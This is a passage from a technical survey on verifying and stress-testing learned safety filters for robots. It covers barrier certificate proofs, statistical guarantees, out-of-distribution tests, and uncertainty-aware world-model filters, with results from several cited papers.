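On each of the diamond's straight sides, some control u keeps the system inside. But near the top corner, staying inside requires a strong push to the left on the right side and a strong push to the right on the left side. At the corner itself, x₂ increases whatever the control does, so the system leaves the set. The system also eventually leaves from any starting state with x₂ above 0.2. The condition fails only at the top and bottom corners, and a random sample of boundary states would almost certainly include neither.

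The cost of an exact proof rises quickly with the number of state variables:

| State variables | Network | Pieces at the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 layers of 512 units | 1,150 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 2 layers of 64 units | 6,545 | 3.3 hours |
| 6 | 3 layers of 32 units | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |

For comparison, the networks of Feng and colleagues have three layers of 512 units and take up to 40 state variables as input. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces the computation needed by training the barrier to have fewer pieces at its boundary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives another exact condition and an algorithm that can prove a certificate valid or show that it isn't.

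In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) give up exactness to handle larger networks, including ones with smooth units. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the system's motion in each region. If the bounds prove that the condition holds, the region needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

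On one benchmark, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 for a general-purpose solver. Verifying a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, while the solver timed out. The hardest case took 36 minutes and about three million regions. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier condition or the function itself was close to zero, so a barrier that satisfies its condition by a wide margin is easier to verify.

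The same approach can bound the residual, which is the error in the safety equation. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training a value function and using a solver to search for a state and time at which this error exceeds a set limit. If the solver finds one, training continues. Once the solver proves that none exist, the limit holds over the whole region and gives one set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another that is guaranteed to lie inside it.

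All of these proofs need a description of how the system moves, which a model-free agent doesn't have. An engineer could fit a neural network to the recorded motion and verify the barrier against the network, since Vertovec and colleagues can compute bounds for such networks too. The proof would hold for the fitted network, but for the robot only if the fit is accurate everywhere in the region. Barrier proofs in continuous time also assume that the controller reacts instantly. If it updates ten times per second, the robot could cross the boundary between updates.

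### What each check covers

Retraining can void any of these certificates, depending on which part changes. If an engineer retrains a policy that has passed 688 trials, the count starts again from zero, even if the new policy seems better. With a verified barrier, the engineer can retrain the task policy behind the filter without voiding the certificate, because the proof of Zhang and colleagues covers every policy that obeys the barrier condition. Retraining the barrier does void it. None of the certificates automatically carries over to changed conditions, such as a wet road.

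| Check | What it proves | For which states | What it assumes | Retraining that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual bound | The value is within r/(1 − γ) of the discounted solution | All states | The largest residual in any state is known | The value network |
| Simulated run | The learned safe policy succeeds | The one state tested | An accurate simulator, including any opponent | The safe policy |
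| Clean trials | The failure rate is below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence | An average over starting states like those tested | Independent trials in the conditions of use | Any policy or filter in the system |
| Conformal correction of the value | The corrected value rarely overstates what the safe policy achieves | An average over states like those used for calibration | The filter leads the robot to the same kinds of states | The value network, either policy or the switching rule |
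| Conformal correction of the set | At most a chosen share of the set is unsafe, with a chosen confidence | An average over the set, for a limited time | Accurate simulated runs | The value network or the safe policy |
| Separate certification data | Some policy keeps the agent in the set for N steps with a chosen probability | Every state in the set, with a chosen confidence | Correct features, finitely many actions and fresh data | The set, if the agent enlarges it |
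| Formal verification | Some control always keeps the system in the set | Every state in the set | Correct equations and a network small enough to check | The barrier network |

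## Testing the learned safe set in conditions it was not trained on

The statistical certificates in the previous section assume that the robot will work in the conditions in which the engineer tested it. In the wet-road example from the first section, the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, but its learned boundary is still at 40 m. If a filter starts full braking only at 40 m, the car hits the wall at 14 m/s. The boundary is wrong by 40 m at 20 m/s but by only 10 m at 10 m/s, so no fixed correction works at every speed.

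Rain changes the dynamics, but it is only one of the conditions that can change. A system may handle one change and fail on another, so it is better to test each separately.

| What changes | Example for the car | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | It trained at up to 20 m/s and now drives at 25 m/s | Keep a range of states out of training, run the safe policy from those labeled safe, and count the crashes |
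| Obstacle layout | It trained with single walls and meets a dead end | Keep whole types of layout out of training, not just random examples of each type |
| Dynamics or disturbances | The road is wet | Change friction, load, delay or wind one at a time, to values beyond the training range |
| Kinds of harm | It learned to avoid walls and meets a ditch | Leave one kind of failure out of training and check whether the filter still prevents it |

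New starting states are the easiest of these to test, but an average over states can hide the dangerous ones. Jang and Xiao ran a simulated quadrotor among a few obstacles, always starting from states their network had labeled safe. Only 0.01% of runs ended in collision. When they started the quadrotor within half a meter of an obstacle, the rate was about 0.3%, thirty times as high. A test should therefore include many states near the boundary.

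### New obstacle layouts

A safety value normally applies to one arrangement of obstacles. To avoid recomputing it whenever something moves, an engineer can train a *conditioned* value function, a network that takes the positions and sizes of the obstacles as well as the robot's state. Jang and Xiao train one for circular obstacles. Their method uses known equations of motion, so it isn't model-free, but a model-free network would have the same problem with unfamiliar layouts.

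Learning the safety value for a single obstacle and taking the lowest value over all the obstacles present can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a car can avoid a pole on its left only by swerving right, and a pole on its right only by swerving left. Each pole alone gives a positive value, so the lowest value is also positive, although the car is certain to hit one of them. Jang and Xiao tested this method with nearly exact single-obstacle values, and the simulated vehicle still collided in 1.3% of runs in layouts with dead ends.

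A network that learns all the layouts together makes errors in both directions, as the first section mentioned. Jang and Xiao try to push the errors toward caution in three ways:

1. The network's output is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus an amount that can't be negative, so the value can't be much higher than the present margin (the distance is slightly smoothed).
2. Training rewards high values, but penalizes any state labeled safe in which even the best action would let the value fall. If there were no such states, the robot could always keep its value at zero or above, so every state labeled safe would really be safe.
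3. A search looks for arrangements of up to six nearby obstacles that break this rule, and the network trains on the worst ones.

Ordinary training penalizes both positive and negative residuals, so it doesn't favor caution. Jang and Xiao prove that even a function with zero residual almost everywhere can be too high, though never too low. The errors come from creases where the function's slope changes suddenly, and random samples almost never land on them.

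The penalty doesn't guarantee that the rule holds everywhere. With the search, the rule failed in about 0.08% of the arrangements kept out of training, compared with 0.22% without the search.

Jang and Xiao compared their network with six other methods on a Dubins car in twelve types of layout, including scenes 6.5 times larger than those in training. Each run started in a state the method had labeled safe and followed that method's safe policy for one second. The table shows five of the methods.

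| Method | Highest collision rate in nine types of layout | Highest rate in all twelve | Share of the true safe set found in dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Xiao | 0% | 0.004% | 96.7% |
| PCR+ExactBC | 0.6% | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| OCR | 1.1% | 1.3% | 99.2% |
| ORN-CBF | 2.7% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| HJRNO | 14.6% | 16.4% | 99.1% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because PCR+ExactBC, OCR and ORN-CBF trained for less than half as long. Even values computed on a fine grid led to collisions in up to 0.2% of runs.

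In the remaining three types of layout, the car often had more than six obstacles nearby. The network accepts at most six, so the program merged neighboring obstacles into larger ones. This is cautious, but it excludes safe points, and with eight obstacles the network labeled only 86% of the safe set as safe. Some merged obstacles were also larger than any in training, and in one crowded scene the network wrongly labeled 784 grid points as safe. A simple check of whether the inputs lay within the training range would have flagged all of them.

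*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) presents ORN-CBF. The robot computes its distance to the observed obstacles directly, and the network learns only how much to subtract to account for the robot's motion. Since the network can't subtract a negative amount, no error can make it label an observed obstacle safe. It can still label a state safe when a crash is unavoidable. When the car is 30 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s on a dry road, its network should subtract 40, which gives −10. If it subtracts only 25, the value is +5 and the car crashes from a state labeled safe. The method gives no protection against obstacles that the sensors miss.

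In simulations and hardware tests with ground and flying robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed ones. But in Jang and Xiao's tests, one of these methods, ORN-CBF, labeled some unsafe states safe in every scene. Jang and Xiao had to adapt its inputs, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Their own network has the same subtractive structure, so that structure can't explain why their network avoided collisions. When they trained their network in the ordinary way, it also labeled some unsafe states safe, and up to 0.14% of runs ended in a collision.

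Correct labels don't prevent collisions if the safe policy is poor. Jang and Xiao also used an existing method to train separate networks for individual rooms. In the largest rooms, at least 99.3% of the states that these networks labeled safe were safe, but the quadrotor still collided in about 13% of runs from such states. It could have avoided the obstacles, but the learned policy failed to steer it around them. An engineer should therefore test the labels and the safe policy separately.

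### Conditions that change along the way

One way to handle wet roads is to assume that every road is wet. The car then has to stay at least 80 m from the wall at 20 m/s, even in dry weather. Another way is to learn a separate safe set for each braking strength and use the one that matches the current road. This works only if the road stays the same until the car has stopped.

Suppose the road is dry until 50 m before the wall and wet after that. When the car is 60 m from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, the dry-road safe set gives it a value of +20. But even if the car brakes fully from that point, it reaches the wet part at 17.3 m/s and needs another 60 m to stop, with only 50 m left. To stop in time, it had to start braking at least 65 m from the wall.

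Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, address this problem for drones in wind. From the drone's point of view, wind that gets stronger further down a street is wind that gets stronger over time. So before the flight they learn safety values for winds that grow at various rates. During the flight, the filter works as follows:

1. The drone measures the present wind and how fast it has been rising.
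2. It calculates how long the wind would take to reach its known maximum at that rate. For example, a wind of 2 m/s that rises by 0.5 m/s every second reaches 6 m/s after 8 seconds.
3. It looks up whether it could get back within that time to a region where it is safe in any wind, such as the open sky above the buildings.
4. If the planned action would endanger this return, the filter changes the action as little as possible.

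The simulated drone had to visit ten goals among tall buildings, with wind that was strongest near the ground. Tonkens and colleagues ran each method 50 times with random winds. The last column gives how close the drone came to each goal, averaged over the goals.

| What the filter assumes about the wind | How the values were computed | Runs with a violation | Distance to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
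| Stays as it is now | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Stays as it is now | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Is at its maximum everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Keeps rising at the recent rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Keeps rising at the recent rate | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The new assumption almost eliminated violations when the values came from a grid. With a neural network, a third of the runs still failed, and many of these failures happened outside the windy areas. Most of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from errors in the learned values.

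Tonkens and colleagues also flew a small real drone among stacked boxes and simulated the wind by altering its position measurements. The drone crashed in four of five flights when the filter assumed constant wind and in none of five with the new method. Five flights without a crash are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

The method needs a model of the drone, although Tonkens and colleagues say it could be extended to reinforcement learning without one. It also needs the disturbance to change gradually. When a car drives from dry asphalt onto ice, the rate at which the road had been changing does not predict the sudden change.

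### A bound for rooms the robot has not seen

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses model-free learning to train a robot to navigate rooms with a camera. Training has two stages. In the *Sim* stage, the robot practices in simulated rooms with random furniture, where collisions do no harm. It learns a task policy, and it uses the discounted safety equation, with γ rising from 0.8 toward 1, to learn a safety critic and a backup policy. In the *Lab* stage, it adapts to more realistic rooms with a switching filter always on. It then works in *Real* rooms that it has never seen.

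The robot doesn't learn just one task policy. At the start of each run, it draws a random vector that influences which route it takes, and the Lab stage adjusts the distribution of these vectors. This allows Hsu, Ren and colleagues to use a *PAC-Bayes bound*, which limits how much worse the robot can do in new rooms than in the Lab rooms. Write R_Lab for the average share of runs without a collision in N Lab rooms and R_new for the expected share in new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

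$$R_{\text{new}} \ge R_{\text{Lab}} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

P₀ is the distribution of policies before the Lab stage, and P is the distribution after it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so the guarantee gets weaker the more the Lab stage changes the policies. With KL = 5 and δ = 0.01, the penalty in the guarantee is 8 percentage points for 1,000 Lab rooms and 25 for 100. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* therefore needs at least a few hundred Lab rooms, which were also simulated in the experiments.

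For the most realistic rooms, Hsu, Ren and colleagues used 1,000 Lab rooms and then tested a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real places. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Method | Guaranteed | Unseen simulated rooms | Real robot, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safety filter | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Same method without the filter | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
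| SQRL | None | 71.3% | 66.7% |

These results are consistent with the bound, and the filter more than doubled the share of runs guaranteed to be free of collisions. But a guarantee of 70.8% still allows collisions in 29% of runs, which would be far too many in a home. The guarantee is also an average over rooms, so the robot could collide every time in a particular kitchen.

The bound also assumes that the Lab and Real rooms come from the same distribution. It covers new arrangements of familiar furniture, but changes in dynamics, such as those caused by a newly waxed floor, fall outside it and require new Lab training. In a test with simpler simulated rooms, Hsu, Ren and colleagues raised the robot's minimum speed after the Sim stage and then let it adapt. In unseen rooms, it avoided collisions in 88.7% of runs, compared with 95.4% at the original speeds.

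### Learning danger from labeled images

The methods described so far need the distance to the obstacles, at least during training. For a robot arm that pulls a block out of a tower, it is hard to say which measurement shows that the tower is about to fall. It is easier to record many attempts and mark the images in which the tower has fallen.

A *latent safety filter* learns from such recordings. An encoder compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a second network predicts how the latent state will change after each action. Together they form a *world model*. A classifier learns from the labels which latent states are failures, and its output replaces the safety margin. The agent then learns a safety value by practicing inside the world model. This method uses a model, but learns it from experience, so nobody has to supply equations.

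The filter can predict the next latent state and check its safety value, or it can score the proposed action directly with a critic. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in simulation, using vision networks pretrained on large image collections. Prediction probably works better when the vision network suits a world model, and the critic works better otherwise. Adapting the vision network to the safety task greatly improved collision avoidance. But it also changed the latent states, so the old world model could no longer predict them and only the critic was usable.

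A world model is unreliable in situations that its recordings don't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which a Dubins car had never driven into one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted what would happen there, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the real car drive into the forbidden region.

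Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here p_k is the probability distribution over outcomes that network k predicts, and H measures how spread out a distribution is. If all K networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, because the networks agree on how random the outcome is. If each network assigns high probability to a different outcome, u is high, which suggests that they lack data.

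The filter counts a prediction as a failure if u exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, the method from the previous section, using recordings held out of training. In most of these recordings, u stays below the threshold at all but a small fraction of the steps. The safety value then accounts for both known failures and unfamiliar predictions, so the robot also avoids states from which it would inevitably reach unfamiliar ones.

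This procedure limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't say how many unfamiliar situations the filter will miss.

To test for harm that never appears in the data, Seo and colleagues trained a Dubins car on 1,000 safe recordings. None showed the car entering the two strips at the edges of the map that it was supposed to avoid. The filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognized only 43% of the unsafe states.

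The strips were harmful, but the method also depends on their being unfamiliar. Suppose the recordings often show a robot arm scratching a table, but nobody has labeled scratches as failures. The networks then learn to predict scratches accurately, so the filter doesn't block them. An engineer should test for this separately by keeping one kind of failure in the recordings but removing its labels.

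In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

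The simpler score measures only how much the networks' average predictions vary, so randomness can raise it even when there is enough data. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that played Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter that accounted only for labeled failures.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

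UNISafe relies on its networks disagreeing when they are wrong, but Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that the networks may all make the same mistake. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a Dubins car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved at 1.5 times its training speed. The networks agreed as closely inside the zone as outside it, so the uncertainty score stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

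This is unsurprising, because the car's position and steering were familiar and only their consequences had changed. The braking car would have the same problem on a wet road if its camera couldn't detect the water.

Another existing method, ACoFi, compares the safety value of each action with the value that its training equation gives. It also failed, because both values came from the same wrong world model.

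Cao and Bansal instead compare the prediction with what happens next. At each step their filter does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one it gets from the new image.
2. It uses recent distances to choose a radius for the likely error of the next prediction.
3. It searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
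4. If this lowest value is below a threshold, the safe policy takes over.

The method adjusts the radius in response to the errors. If an error falls outside the radius, the method lowers a parameter by 0.04, which makes the next radius larger. If an error falls inside, it raises the parameter by 0.01, which makes the next radius smaller. Over time, the changes balance if about 20% of the errors fall outside. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search from including too many unrealistic states.

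In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also prove a bound on how often the errors exceed the radius, but it is weak for short runs. With the settings in their simulated arm experiment, it allows errors larger than the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. The bound covers only prediction errors, not collisions.

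In the main hardware test, a robot arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. Cao and Bansal took 20 successful and 20 failed action sequences in each of three conditions and replayed them with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. In normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, while ACoFi and the filter without any adaptation prevented few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

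The new filter can respond only after a prediction error has appeared. If the car coasts toward the wall on a wet road, a dry-road model predicts its motion correctly, because wet and dry roads differ only when the car brakes. If the car first brakes 40 m from the wall, the error appears too late for it to stop. A short burst of full braking at 100 m would reveal the problem in time. After a tenth of a second, the car's speed would be 19.75 m/s instead of the predicted 19.5 m/s.

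### The cost of blocking the unfamiliar

A novelty detector is also a learned network, so an engineer who didn't trust the safety value may not trust the uncertainty score either. The usual reply is that refusing an unfamiliar action is easier than predicting its outcome. The filter can reject a strange movement without predicting whether it would topple the tower, and its designers can set the threshold without any examples of unfamiliar failures.

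The test with the forbidden strips supports this reply, since the filter avoided a danger it had no examples of, but the slippery car case supports the objection, because the detector missed a change that looked familiar. Not every detector has to be learned. Jang and Xiao's check compares obstacle sizes with known limits, and Cao and Bansal compare predictions with observations (though a learned encoder still interprets the images).

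Refusing an action also helps only if the robot has a safe alternative. A robot arm can often hold still, but a car at 20 m/s has to brake or steer on the unfamiliar road, using a backup policy learned from the same data as the rest of the system.

As a filter refuses more actions, unfinished runs can rise much faster than failures fall. In the block experiment, UNISafe had 100 fewer failures per 1,000 runs than the filter that used only labeled failures, but 70 more unfinished runs. That is an improvement if a failure is worse than an unfinished run. With the simpler uncertainty score, the arm had 20 fewer failures than with UNISafe but 200 more unfinished runs, or ten for each additional failure prevented. It also succeeded less often than with no filter, so the filter must have stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

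Cao and Bansal saw a similar problem in a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the time step or delayed the images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, handed control to the safe policy and stalled. Their own filter had somewhat more failures but completed more tasks.

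A robot that never moves would have no collisions, so collision counts alone can't show whether a filter is too cautious. The simulated drone that assumed maximum wind everywhere had no violations, but it often stayed in its starting region. An engineer can measure needless interventions by replaying runs that succeeded without a filter and counting how many still succeed with one, as Cao and Bansal did with the tomato.

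A safety threshold that is too cautious in one environment may be needed in others. In one of the real rooms in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, the filter kept the robot away from the center, and all three runs ended before the robot reached its target. The filter's threshold was a predicted clearance of 0.10. When Hsu, Ren and colleagues lowered it to 0.05, the robot reached the target. But in unseen simulated rooms, the lower threshold cut the success rate from 78.6% to 67.8%.
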